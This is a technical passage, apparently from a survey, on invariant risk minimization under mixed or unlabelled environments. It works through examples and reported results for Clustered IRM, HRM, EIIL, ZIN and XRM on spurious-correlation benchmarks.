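Murata, Nitanda and Suzuki (2025), in *Clustered Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid fully separate training. They assume that the environments fall into K clusters, with unknown membership, and look for one representation that serves all of them and a separate predictor for each cluster. In the notation of IRM, the aim is to find Φ, predictors w₁, …, w_K and a cluster k(e) for each environment such that

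w_k(e) ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ), for every e in E_tr

In the three-input example, Φ = (X₁, X₂) meets this condition with weights (1, 1) in one cluster and (1, −1) in the other. Φ can include X₂ because its weight only has to be constant within each cluster.

Clustered IRM identifies the clusters and the invariant features simultaneously, so it doesn't need the side information that P-IRM uses. Murata and colleagues prove that the number of training environments required for this is of order

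d_sp + K²

where d_sp is the dimension of the spurious features. Their numerical experiments support the framework.

The spurious dimension appears in this bound only once, instead of once per cluster. Counting equations and unknowns shows why sharing Φ can have that effect. Assume that the clusters are known and that the spurious features have unit variance and means μₑ that vary as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model. A combination of spurious features with weights u is stable within cluster k if u·μₑ has the same value tₖ in all of that cluster's environments. Each environment adds one equation, and the unknowns are the d_sp weights and the K values tₖ, so in general d_sp + K environments are enough to force u to zero. With six spurious features and three clusters, shared training needs nine environments and separate training needs 21.

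If the clusters are unknown, the right grouping must also be identifiable from the environments. For example, four environments could combine c = 1 or −1 with σ² = 1 or 4, with K = 2. Grouping them by c makes (X₁, X₂) a valid representation, with a summed risk of 10. Grouping them by σ² makes (X₁, X₃) valid, because its best weights depend on σ² but not on c, and lowers the summed risk to 3.1. Minimizing risk over valid solutions, as IRM does, would therefore select the second grouping and keep the spurious feature. Adding a third noise level for each value of c would rule out this solution, because one of the two clusters would then have to contain environments with different noise levels.

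The choice of K matters for the same reason. If K equals the number of environments, each environment can have its own cluster, so every representation meets the condition and nothing removes X₃.

### A new environment without a group label

Both methods produce predictors for particular groups, so a user in a new environment has to know which one applies. With P-IRM, the user chooses the group in advance from side information, for example by training on recent papers in order to classify future ones. Choraria and colleagues explicitly give up IRM's worst-case goal in exchange for better performance where such information exists. Without it, P-IRM provides no basis for choosing a group. Clustered IRM finds its clusters without side information, but the user still has to choose among its K predictors.

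In the table of errors for the three-input example, the right group's predictor has an error of 1, the wrong group's has 5, and X₁ alone has 2. If the user picks the right group with probability q, the expected error is 5 − 4q, which is lower than that of X₁ alone only if q exceeds 75%. Below that, X₁ alone is better both on average and in the worst case. A user who trusts the probabilities could instead combine the two predictors as X₁ + (2q − 1)·X₂, which has an expected error of 1 + 4q(1 − q). This expected error is never above 2, but at q = 0.75 the actual error is 3.25 if the less likely group is the true one.

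A few labelled examples from the new environment can show which group it belongs to. If the user picks the predictor with the lower squared error on these examples, the choice is right 75% of the time with one example, 96% with five and 99.5% with ten. These figures hold if the new environment belongs to one of the two groups and training has found both predictors exactly. If the environment belongs to neither group, the user can keep the shared representation of Clustered IRM and fit a new predictor on top, which takes more labels.

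Using unlabelled inputs to choose the group is riskier. The distribution of X₁ and X₂ does not depend on c, so these inputs give no information about the group. The covariance between X₂ and X₃ equals c·σ², so it does indicate the group, but only while X₃ keeps its old relation to Y. If that relation reverses in the new environment, the covariance changes sign and the user picks the wrong group. X₃, the spurious feature that IRM removed from the predictor, would then cause errors through the choice of group.

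The fully invariant predictor needs no group label. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) proves that invariance across all possible environments and low error in the training environments together guarantee out-of-distribution generalization. Under concept shift, these conditions conflict because the invariant features may leave much of the label unexplained. In the example, only X₁ keeps its relation to Y, but a predictor that uses only X₁ has twice the error of the predictor for the correct group.

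Dropping X₂ is still better when the group is uncertain, a wrong choice would be harmful and the effect of X₂ could plausibly have either sign. If the coefficient of X₂ can lie anywhere between L and U, the weight on X₂ with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, (L + U)/2. For coefficients between −1 and 1, the midpoint is zero, so dropping X₂ is optimal. For coefficients between 1 and 2, it is 1.5, which gives a worst-case error of 1.25 at σ² = 1, compared with 5 for X₁ alone. A user who knows this range does better to keep X₂ even without knowing the group, although IRM would discard it.

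## What if one environment contains several segments that behave differently?

Partial invariance and Clustered IRM sort whole environments into groups, so they assume that one relation holds throughout each environment. But a hospital's records may combine emergency and routine admissions, and a year of traffic data contains both working days and holidays. IRM treats each environment as a single distribution, so its constraint applies to the mixture of segments, not to each one separately.

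### How segments combine

Suppose that each segment has the same distribution wherever it occurs, and that environments differ only in how much of each segment they contain. The average label for a representation value h is then

Eᵉ[Y | Φ(X) = h] = Σₛ Pᵉ(s | h)·E[Y | Φ(X) = h, s]

The weight Pᵉ(s | h) is the probability that an example from environment e belongs to segment s, given that Φ(X) = h. It equals the segment's share of the environment if Φ(X) has the same distribution in every segment. Otherwise it also depends on h, because some values of Φ(X) are more common in one segment than another. *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference in the Presence of Discrete Latent Variables* (Christiansen and Peters, 2018) derives the same formula for the full distribution of the label, with segment distributions that stay fixed and weights that may change over time.

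If the average label for h is the same in every segment, the weighted average is that same number, because the weights sum to 1. A relation that holds in every segment therefore also holds in any mixture of them. Problems arise from relations that differ between segments.

### A spurious relation can look stable

Suppose both labels and both colours are equally common in a set of images. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of segment A and 30% of segment B. If two environments are each half A and half B, colour agrees with the label in 0.5·90% + 0.5·30% = 60% of cases in both, so it counts as an invariant feature. In a new environment containing only segment B, a classifier that relies on colour would be wrong 70% of the time.

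If the segments' shares differ only slightly between environments, the evidence against colour is weak. When segment A makes up 55% of one environment and 45% of the other, colour agrees with the label in 63% and 57% of cases, respectively. That gap is 6 points, compared with 60 between the pure segments. The IRMv1 penalty depends on squared deviations, so a gap one tenth as large produces a penalty roughly one hundredth as large.

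Small gaps also require much more data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the diversity of environments with a separation parameter γ. For shifts driven by the label, they find that the threshold sample size is proportional to 1/γ². If mixing reduces γ in proportion to the gap, the 55:45 split would need 100 times as much data as the pure segments.

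If the segments' shares are known and differ between the two environments, weighting the environments can in principle separate the segments. Weights of 5.5 and −4.5 recover segment A, since 5.5·63% − 4.5·57% = 90%. MM-REx uses this kind of extrapolation, which magnifies sampling errors about sevenfold in this example. If the shares are the same in both environments, no weights can separate the segments.

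Mixing can hide one spurious feature while leaving another visible. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, give an example with photographs of cats and dogs, taken on grass or in water and signed by either Irma or Eric. They define four pure environments:

| Environment | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | water, Irma | grass, Eric |
| 2 | grass, Eric | water, Irma |
| 3 | water, Eric | grass, Irma |
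| 4 | grass, Irma | water, Eric |

The first training environment is 90% environment 1 and 10% environment 2. The second is 90% environment 3 and 10% environment 4. A photograph signed by Irma shows a cat 90% of the time in the first mixture and 10% in the second, so the signature is clearly unstable. But a photograph with water shows a cat 90% of the time in both. Splitting the mixtures into their original environments shows that the background is just as unreliable as the signature.

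The split rules out only representations that use the background alone. A representation that contains both animal and background still satisfies IRM's constraint after the split because the animal determines the label in this example, as explained earlier for noiseless labels. The example would be more convincing if the animal were sometimes hard to recognise.

Liu and colleagues also prove that adding an environment does not narrow the set of apparently invariant features if the best invariant representation found so far has the same relation to the label in that environment. Adding more environments with the same hidden mix therefore does not solve the problem. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) uses the term "falsity exposure" for the requirement that spurious relations vary across the training groups. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment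 Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves that the graph-learning algorithms it studies have the same limit.

Complete mixing can even make two opposite situations indistinguishable. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, describe two processes that each generate a label and two binary features in two equally large environments:

| | Agreement of feature 1 with label | Agreement of feature 2 with label |
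|---|---|---|
| Process 1 | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Process 2 | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

Feature 1 is invariant in the first process, and feature 2 in the second. When the environments are pooled, both processes produce exactly the same distribution, in which feature 1 agrees with the label 75% of the time and feature 2 agrees 85% of the time. On image versions of the two tasks, IRM with the correct environment labels reached test accuracies of 66.4% and 84.7%. If each recorded environment were instead an equal mixture of the original two, IRM could not identify which feature is invariant. It would follow feature 2, which agrees with the label more often, whenever the two features disagreed. Under the first process, its accuracy would then drop to 10% in a test environment where feature 2 agreed with the label 10% of the time.

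### A useful relation can look unstable

The opposite mistake is also possible. Let Y equal X plus noise in segment A and 3X plus noise in segment B, with X and the noise each having mean zero and variance 1 in both segments. The slope in a mixed environment is the average of the two slopes, weighted by the segments' shares. An environment that is 80% A has a slope of 0.8·1 + 0.2·3 = 1.4, and one that is 50% A has a slope of 2.0.

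This looks like concept shift between whole environments, although the relation within each segment is the same in both. Since no predictor that uses X alone is optimal in both environments, IRM with an unlimited penalty predicts zero. The mean squared errors are:

| Predictor | Error at 80% A | Error at 50% A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (IRM without the segment) | 3.60 | 6.00 |
| 1.7·X (ERM on both environments) | 1.73 | 2.09 |
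| X in segment A, 3·X in segment B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last predictor uses a representation that contains both X and the segment. The average label is then X in segment A and 3X in segment B, regardless of the mix of segments in the environment, so including the segment restores invariance. A linear predictor on top needs two inputs, one equal to X in segment A and zero elsewhere, and the other equal to X in segment B and zero elsewhere. The user must also know which segment each new example belongs to.

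Differences in the inputs between segments can distort the relation even when the segments' shares are stable. If X has variance 4 in segment B instead of 1, and the environment is half A and half B, the average label is about 1.7·X near zero but about 2.9·X at X = 3. The relation is a straight line within each segment, but it curves when the segments are combined because large inputs are more likely to come from B.

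A hidden segment can also shift the average label without changing any slope. In an example from Christiansen and Peters, Y is the sum of X, a hidden variable H and noise. When the average of H changes over time, so does the average of Y for a given X, and ordinary invariant causal prediction rejects X even though X is a cause of Y. They note that when some causes are hidden, the method often returns an empty set, which is not wrong but uninformative.

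In *Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning for Disentangling Cellular Heterogeneity*, Aliee, Kapl and colleagues (2023) point out that a gene's effect on a trait may depend on a patient's mutations, cancer subtype or treatment history. A strictly invariant model would then probably omit mechanisms that matter for the patient's outcome. Their model splits a cell's representation into two parts. The distribution of the first part may depend on biological information such as disease state, and the distribution of the second may depend on the environment, such as the laboratory. Only the first part needs a stable relation to the label. They report better results than existing methods on human blood-cell and lung-cancer data, but the approach relies on having a record of the relevant biological information.

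### The segment as an input or as an environment

Adding the segment to the representation would also allow IRM to keep the spurious colour. The label agrees with the colour in 90% of cases in segment A and 30% in segment B, regardless of how the segments are mixed, so using colour and segment together satisfies IRM's constraint. Treating A and B as separate environments instead shows that colour is unstable, but it also makes IRM discard X in the example with slopes of 1 and 3.

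In both examples, the relation differs between segments but stays fixed within each. We cannot tell from these data alone which relation to keep. That depends on whether the relation within a segment will persist in new environments. A doctor might expect a drug's different effects on children and adults to persist, but there is much less reason to expect this of the link between animals and backgrounds in one photographer's pictures.

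Christiansen and Peters show that invariance means little if the number of segments is unrestricted. Each observation can then form its own segment, and any set of variables has a "stable" relation to the label within every segment. They therefore allow only a few segments, usually two. They call a set of variables h-invariant ("h" for hidden) if the regression within each segment is the same at all times, even if the share of observations in each segment changes.

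Their method tests this without observing the segments:

1. Divide the data into environments, such as consecutive blocks of time.
2. For a candidate set of variables, fit a switching regression in each environment. This model assumes that every observation follows one of a few regressions, and estimates the coefficients, noise levels and shares together.
3. Compute a confidence region for the coefficients and noise levels in each environment, and reject the set if the regions have no point in common.
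4. As in invariant causal prediction, report only the variables that appear in all the sets that pass.

In one simulated example, the slope of Y on its cause is 1 in the first regime and 2 in the second. The cause passes because these two slopes stay the same over time. The other two measured variables fail because their slopes change over time even within a regime. The guarantee against false selections carries over from invariant causal prediction, with the h-invariant set in place of S*.

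This method is the closest published counterpart to segment-level invariance, but it extends invariant causal prediction, not IRM, so it still chooses among measured variables. Its standard form also assumes Gaussian noise and segments that are independent of the inputs, although the simulations suggest it tolerates some violations. A spurious feature whose relation to the label never changes within a segment would also pass the test, so the method still needs environments that differ in more than their mix of segments.

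### The cost of finer segments

Splitting a mixed environment into smaller ones may help, but the split has to follow real differences. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that random subsets of one dataset all have the same distribution, so they add no diversity. Splitting on the wrong variable can destroy the invariance, as noted earlier. Smaller environments also make the penalty harder to estimate.

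Sampling noise inflates the squared derivative in the IRMv1 penalty, as described earlier. For a segment with n examples, the average excess is v/n, where v is the variance of the derivative across examples. If 10,000 examples are split into two equal segments, each has 5,000 examples and an average excess of v/5,000. With 100 equal segments, each has 100 examples and an average excess of v/100, which is 50 times larger. There are also 50 times as many segments, so the total excess across segments is 2,500 times larger.

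In the two-input example, the number of segments changes which predictor has the lower training objective. For the correct predictor X₁ at e² = 1, the true derivative is zero and v is 4. The average excess per segment is 0.0008 with two segments and 0.04 with 100. At λ = 1,000, the penalty raises the objective for X₁ from its risk of 1 to 1.8 with two segments and to 41 with 100. The zero predictor has a risk of 2 and no penalty, so its objective is 2 in both cases, higher than that of X₁ with two segments but much lower with 100.

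The two-batch estimate described earlier removes this bias, but the product of the averages from a segment's two halves is still noisy. When the true derivative is zero, the product has a standard deviation of 2v/n, twice the bias that the method removes. For X₁, this standard deviation is 0.0016 with 5,000 observations in a segment and 0.08 with 100. Averaging over the segments reduces the noise, but the average over 100 segments of 100 observations is still about seven times as noisy as the average over two segments of 5,000. Drawing new halves from the same observations at every step averages out the noise from the random split, but the noise from the original sample remains.

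*Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same trade-off for V-REx. If each segment has few observations, the sampling error in the summed penalty grows with the square of the number of segments, while the true penalty for a spurious feature grows only linearly. In the paper's simplified model, V-REx selects the spurious feature with probability at least 1/4 once the number of segments exceeds a constant times √n, where n is now the total number of observations. Quadrupling the data would therefore only double the number of segments the method can handle.

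They tested this on Colored MNIST by dividing its two training environments into equal pieces while keeping the total at 50,000 images. As the number of pieces grew from two to 1,024, the test accuracy of IRMv1 and V-REx fell to 50.4% and 51.7%, close to guessing. The best of the nine existing methods, IRM games, scored 58.3%. The pieces all came from the same two environments, so the experiment measures the harm from splitting but not the benefit of exposing hidden segments.

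A calculation for squared loss and labels of ±1 suggests why IRMv1 failed. With 1,024 pieces, each has about 49 images. For the colour-only predictor that best fits the pooled data, the true penalty is 0.02 per piece, and sampling error adds another 0.02 on average. For the best digit-only predictor, the true penalty is zero, but sampling error adds 0.015. A large λ then makes both predictors score worse than predicting zero. In the earlier example with agreement of 90% and 30%, the colour predictor's true penalty would be much larger relative to the sampling error, so IRM could work with smaller segments.

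Merging similar pieces would reduce the noise, but Lin and colleagues point out that this is hard to do well without knowing where the spurious relation changes. Their method instead predicts an example's position, such as its time, first from the representation alone and then from the representation and the label together. If the representation is invariant, knowing the label should not improve the prediction. This comparison groups examples by label instead of by position, so each group stays large. The method reached 67.2% with 1,024 pieces.

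### Wrong and missing environment labels

There is little published evidence on IRM with mislabelled environments. Most of the work above is theory, small constructed examples or tests of other methods. There seems to be no standard experiment that corrupts a known share of the environment labels and measures the effect on IRM.

Under the mixture formula, if a fraction m of the examples in each of two equally large environments are labelled as belonging to the other, the difference between the environments shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2m. In Colored MNIST, assigning 25% of the examples to the wrong environment would change the reliability of colour from 80% and 90% to 82.5% and 87.5%. For squared loss, the true penalty on a colour-based predictor would fall to a quarter. At 50%, the difference between the environments would vanish. The digit would remain invariant at every error rate, as long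 as the errors in the environment labels did not depend on the class label.

Correct environment labels are not necessarily the most useful either. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) shows that the two environments supplied with Colored MNIST do not contrast in colour as strongly as they could, and that repartitioning the same images improved IRM's test accuracy.

The closest experiment on missing environment labels is in *Context is Environment* (2023), which tests a different method, ICRM. ICRM gives a model several other examples from the same environment as context for each prediction. When the training contexts instead came from all environments pooled together, accuracy fell on FEMNIST, which contains characters from different writers, and on Rotated MNIST, but hardly changed on tissue images from different hospitals or on artificially corrupted photographs. The paper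 suggests that environment labels matter when the useful context is specific to one environment, such as other characters by the same writer, and matter less when the model mainly needs examples of the same class.

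## Can useful environments be found when none are labelled?

If a dataset has no environment labels, an algorithm can try to infer them, which is called environment inference. The problem is circular because IRM needs environments in which spurious relations vary, but an algorithm must already have some idea of which relations are spurious to look for such environments. Liu and colleagues describe this circularity and hope to exploit it, since a rough split may expose some spurious features, which then make a better split possible. Every method must still start from an assumption that nobody can check from the inputs and labels alone.

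### Why pooled data are not enough

The previous section described two processes that produce the same pooled data, although feature 1 is invariant in one and feature 2 in the other. Lin and colleagues devised them for the paper that introduced ZIN, a method described below. In both cases, the pooled data look like this:

| Features that agree with the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
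| Feature 1 only | 11.25% |
| Feature 2 only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

An algorithm given only these data must return the same model for both processes. Whichever feature the model relies on is spurious under one of the processes, so the model's accuracy under that process could drop to 10%, as described earlier for feature 2.

Lin and colleagues extend the example to a general theorem. They count the direct causes of the label as the invariant features, and show that a different process, with different invariant features, can generate the same pooled distribution. For one invariant feature X_v and one spurious feature X_s, the proof rests on the identity

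P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)·P(Y | X_s)·P(X_v | Y, X_s)

The right-hand side describes a way to generate the data by drawing X_s first, then the label given X_s, then X_v given both. This gives the original distribution, but X_s is now a cause of the label and X_v an effect. Every joint distribution has such a factorisation, so more pooled data does not help.

### Splitting by a reference model's mistakes

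*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL) starts from the assumption that ordinary training mostly learns the spurious features. The method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model Φ̃, for instance by ERM.
2. Keep Φ̃ fixed and give each example i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e. Choose these probabilities to maximise the size of the IRMv1 gradient, |∇_{w|w=1} (1/N)·Σᵢ qᵢ(e)·ℓ(w·Φ̃(xᵢ), yᵢ)|, where N is the number of examples.
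3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, using IRM or another method that needs environments.

With two classes and two environments, we can work out the best split by hand. Scaling up the reference model's output lowers the loss on examples it classifies correctly and raises the loss on those it misclassifies, so their derivatives have opposite signs and cancel when the examples share an environment. The gradients are therefore largest when one environment holds all the correctly classified examples and the other holds all the misclassified ones.

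Suppose the reference model for Colored MNIST uses only colour. The split then puts every image whose colour matches its label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour agrees with the label in 100% of cases in the first and 0% in the second, a much sharper contrast than the original 80% and 90%. The digit still agrees with the label in 75% of cases in both, because it is independent of colour given the label. The split therefore gives IRM a strong basis for dropping colour but none for dropping the digit.

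In the experiment, EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. The reported margins for EIIL and IRM (±2.7 and ±2.3 points) overlap, so the inferred environments seem to have been as good as the original ones, but not clearly better.

The same reasoning shows how EIIL fails. If fewer than 10% of the labels in Colored MNIST are flipped, the digit predicts the label better than colour does, and ERM learns the digit. Splitting on this model's mistakes makes the digit look unstable and leaves colour 85% accurate in both environments, so IRM keeps colour, the wrong feature. In experiments, EIIL did at least as well as IRM when more than 20% of labels were flipped, fell between IRM and ERM at 10–20%, and failed below 10%, where ERM did well. EIIL did well at every noise level with a hand-coded reference model that used only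 colour, which confirms that the original reference model caused the failure.

A reference model can also fit the training data too well. On Waterbirds, whose 4,795 training images show land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, ERM classified every training image correctly. This left EIIL no mistakes to use in splitting the data, and it worked better with a reference model whose training had stopped early. The second stage was GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of penalising a gradient. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 60.3% for ERM, 78.7% for EIIL and 84.6% for GroupDRO with the true groups.

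But someone has to decide when to stop training the reference model. Results in *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) show how much this matters. With group labels in the validation data, EIIL's worst-group accuracy was 78.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Without them, it dropped to 64.5% and 41.7%, below the 66.4% and 54.3% that ERM achieved without group labels. Much of EIIL's apparent success without environment labels therefore depended on group labels in the validation data.

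### Alternating between clusters and features

Heterogeneous Risk Minimization (HRM), the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each measured variable, to split the input X into a presumed invariant part Φ = M⊙X and a presumed variant part Ψ = (1 − M)⊙X, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. It then alternates between two steps instead of relying on a single reference model.

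The clustering step looks for groups of examples with different relations between Ψ and the label. It assumes that cluster j follows its own regression f_j(Ψ) with Gaussian noise, and minimises

−(1/N)·Σᵢ log Σⱼ qⱼ·hⱼ(Ψᵢ, yᵢ)

where qⱼ is the cluster's share of the data and hⱼ(Ψᵢ, yᵢ) is the density it assigns to the label of example i. Each example then joins a cluster with a probability proportional to qⱼhⱼ. This resembles the switching regression of Christiansen and Peters, but here the clusters serve as environments.

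The invariance step treats the clusters as environments and minimises

average of Lᵉ + λ·trace(Varₑ(∇_θ Lᵉ))

over the mask and the model's parameters θ. The loss Lᵉ includes a charge for each variable the mask keeps, and the second term penalises differences between environments in the loss gradient. The new mask yields a new Ψ, and the clustering starts again. In the first round, Ψ is the entire input.

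Removing invariant variables from the clustering should help, because they relate to the label in the same way in every environment and so make the clusters harder to tell apart. Liu and colleagues prove this assuming that invariant features add at least as much predictive information across environments as within one. They also prove that if either step produces its ideal result, the other can too. Alternating between the steps therefore has a good stopping point, but isn't guaranteed to reach it from a poor first clustering.

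In the main simulation, 95% of 2,000 training examples came from an environment where one of ten inputs had a strong spurious correlation with the label. In the other 5%, the correlation was weaker and reversed. Liu and colleagues tested each method on ten environments with correlations of varying strength and direction.

| Method | Mean test error | Worst test error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.608 |
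| EIIL | 0.507 | 0.613 |
| IRM with environment labels | 0.456 | 0.472 |
| HRM, one round | 0.488 | 0.577 |
| HRM, repeated rounds | 0.449 | 0.465 |

Repeating the rounds accounts for most of the gain over ERM. Repetition mattered even more in a simulation where the label caused the spurious input. In the most distant test environment, the error was 1.430 after one round and 0.320 after repeated rounds, compared with 0.689 for ERM.

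HRM assumes that the variables are already meaningful, so that it only needs to select among them. It also assumes that the spurious relations differ more between clusters than the causal ones do. When Lin and colleagues ran HRM on the classification simulations described below, it scored about 50% in every setting, no better than guessing, and they do not explain why.

### Splitting by time or location

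ZIN avoids the impossibility result by using more than inputs and labels. It requires an auxiliary variable Z, such as the time or place of a measurement, and learns a function ρ(Z) that divides the examples softly among K environments. For a given division, let Rₖ be the loss weighted by each example's membership of environment k. ZIN solves

minimise over w and Φ, maximise over ρ and w₁, …, w_K:

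R(w∘Φ) + λ·Σₖ [ Rₖ(w∘Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ∘Φ) ]

The bracket measures how much the loss in environment k would fall if that environment had its own predictor wₖ. Training chooses the function ρ whose division makes this gain as large as possible, and Φ has to keep the gain small under that division.

In practice, Lin and colleagues simplify the procedure by training an ordinary model while choosing ρ to maximise a gradient penalty, then fixing ρ and training with that penalty. This is close to EIIL, except that ZIN must treat examples with the same Z alike, while EIIL may assign each example freely.

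That restriction makes a guarantee possible. Let H(Y | A) be the conditional entropy of the label, which measures the uncertainty about Y that remains once A is known. The auxiliary variable has to meet two conditions:

- **Preserving invariance:** H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every possible ρ, where X_v contains all the invariant features.
- **Exposing spurious features:** for each spurious feature X_s, some ρ makes H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) at least as large as a fixed positive number.

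The first condition is that no division of the data by Z makes the invariant features look unstable as a group. The second is that each spurious feature looks unstable under at least one such division. If both conditions hold, ZIN selects exactly the invariant features for a suitable range of λ. ZIN discards some invariant features if the first condition fails and keeps some spurious ones if the second fails.

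These results apply to selecting among observed features, and they need further assumptions. Each feature must add information that the others lack, and the penalty on a spurious feature must not vanish when other features are added. This last assumption fails if the invariant features determine the label completely, the noiseless case in which IRM's constraint also stops working. To prove that the second condition is necessary, Lin and colleagues also assume that two features that are invariant separately are invariant together. Kamath and colleagues' example with two competing features violates this assumption. Lin and colleagues extend the guarantee to linear mixtures of features, but not to general nonlinear representations.

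The first condition holds if the label is independent of Z once X_v is known. For example, a photograph's time and place may affect the background without changing what the animal is. Z cannot be a direct cause or an effect of the label, because it would then carry information about the label that X_v lacks. Concept shift also violates the condition if the relation between X_v and the label changes with Z, as the effect of a bedroom on house prices may change with the year. ZIN is especially vulnerable to this problem because it searches for the division that maximizes instability.

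Lin and colleagues point out that EIIL's free assignment of examples to environments also violates the first condition. An assignment that can depend on the labels can put all the examples of one class in one environment and all those of the other class in another, which makes every imperfect feature look unstable. EIIL avoided this on Colored MNIST because it chose the split to suit a particular reference model.

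### Simulations over time and space

In Lin and colleagues' simulation over time, t runs from 0 to 1. The invariant feature indicates the correct label with a constant probability p_v, while the reliability of the spurious feature changes at t = 0.5. That reliability is 0.999, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 in the four test environments. The table gives accuracy in the worst of them.

| Spurious reliability (first half, second half) | p_v | ERM | EIIL | ZIN, given t | IRM, given the true halves |
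|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999, 0.7 | 0.9 | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 0.999, 0.7 | 0.8 | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.999, 0.9 | 0.9 | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 0.999, 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

ZIN was within a point of IRM in every row, although it had to find the boundary itself. EIIL did worst in the first row, the only row where the invariant feature predicts the pooled labels better than the spurious feature does (90% against about 85%). EIIL assumes that the reference model relies mainly on the spurious feature, but in this row it would have relied mainly on the invariant one.

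A second simulation divides a square into four equal blocks, and the reliability of the spurious feature differs from block to block. ZIN receives the two coordinates of each example, and IRM receives the four true blocks. The table again gives accuracy in the worst test environment.

| Spurious reliability in the four blocks | p_v | ERM | IRM, true blocks | ZIN, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
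| 0.999, 0.999, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9 | 59.5% | 82.2% | 87.2% |
| 0.999, 0.999, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.8 | 27.3% | 71.3% | 78.0% |
| 0.999, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9 | 59.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| 0.999, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.8 | 27.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| 0.999, 0.999, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9 | 44.7% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| 0.999, 0.999, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 16.6% | 70.0% | 77.3% |

The learned division performed better here than the true one. Lin and colleagues conjecture that the true blocks are not the most useful environments when some duplicate others. In the case (0.999, 0.999, 0.7, 0.7), ZIN merged the matching blocks, leaving two environments.

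The results partly support this conjecture. ZIN's lead was 4.3 to 7.3 points when blocks were duplicated, compared with 2.5 and 4.2 points when all four differed. In the simulation over time, where the true division had no duplicates, ZIN had no lead. But ZIN also won with four distinct blocks, so duplication cannot be the whole explanation. Duplicates should not harm IRM when data is unlimited, so any harm probably comes from the smaller environments, which make the penalty noisier. Running IRM on the two merged environments would test the conjecture directly.

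The choice of auxiliary variable Z made a large difference. In the case (0.999, 0.999, 0.8, 0.8) with p_v = 0.8, reliability changes along only one of the two coordinates. ZIN's worst accuracy was 77.2% with that coordinate alone, about the same as with both, but 16.8% with the other coordinate, which violates the second condition. Using the inputs X as Z gave 26.0%, and using X together with the label gave 58.9%. Both violate the first condition. The number of environments K mattered much less.

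The gains were less uniform on real data. Lin and colleagues trained models to predict the prices of houses built in 1900–1950 and tested them on houses built in 1950–2000, with prices normalised within each year. The mean squared error was 0.334 for ZIN with the year as auxiliary variable, 0.446 for IRM on ten-year segments and 0.476 for ERM. When models classified land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the test region, accuracy was 58.3% for ERM, 64.8% for EIIL, 66.1% for ZIN with location and 62.5% for ZIN with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result for climate to its direct effect on land cover type, which violates the first condition.

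The task on CelebA was to recognise smiling when it correlated with gender in training. ZIN's worst accuracy rose from 47.6% with one annotated attribute as auxiliary information to 67.3% with seven. The worst accuracy was 47.6% for ERM and 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. The experiment shows that extra information can help in practice, but it may not satisfy the theory's assumptions, because one of the seven attributes was "high cheekbones", which smiling itself may affect.

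### Mistakes on data a model has not trained on

Like EIIL, XRM, the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, uses a model's mistakes, but it doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment. It splits the data randomly in half and trains one network on each half. Each example is therefore new to one of the networks, which cannot have memorised its label.

Each network minimises cross-entropy on its own half, with equal weight for each class. Meanwhile, XRM changes some of the labels. If the network that has not trained on an example predicts a different class with probability p, XRM replaces the label by that prediction with probability

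(p − 1/n)·n/(n − 1)

where n is the number of classes. With two classes, a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time. This pushes both networks further towards whatever simple rule caused the mistake. On Waterbirds, for example, the label of a land bird on water may change to "water bird", after which the background predicts the labels better than before.

After training, XRM puts an example into one environment if both networks predict its original label and into the other if either does not. XRM chooses settings such as the learning rate by taking the pair of networks with the most changed labels at the end of training, so it needs no environment labels for validation.

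Pezeshki and colleagues then trained GroupDRO on groups defined by class and inferred environment. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three ways of defining the groups.

| Dataset | Classes only | Human annotations | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
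| Colored MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |

On the first four datasets, XRM averaged 80.4%, almost equal to the 80.5% for human annotations. The large gap on Colored MNIST arises because colour predicts the label well in both of the original environments, so GroupDRO doesn't discourage a model from using it. XRM puts the images with the unusual colour into groups of their own, where a colour-based model does very badly.

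These experiments support the inferred environments, but they used GroupDRO and other group-based methods instead of IRM, so they are not evidence for the IRM penalty. Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the inferred environments on five image benchmarks with CORAL, a method that aligns the covariances of features across environments. Average accuracy was within about 1.2 points of CORAL with human annotations on four benchmarks, but about six points lower on DomainNet.

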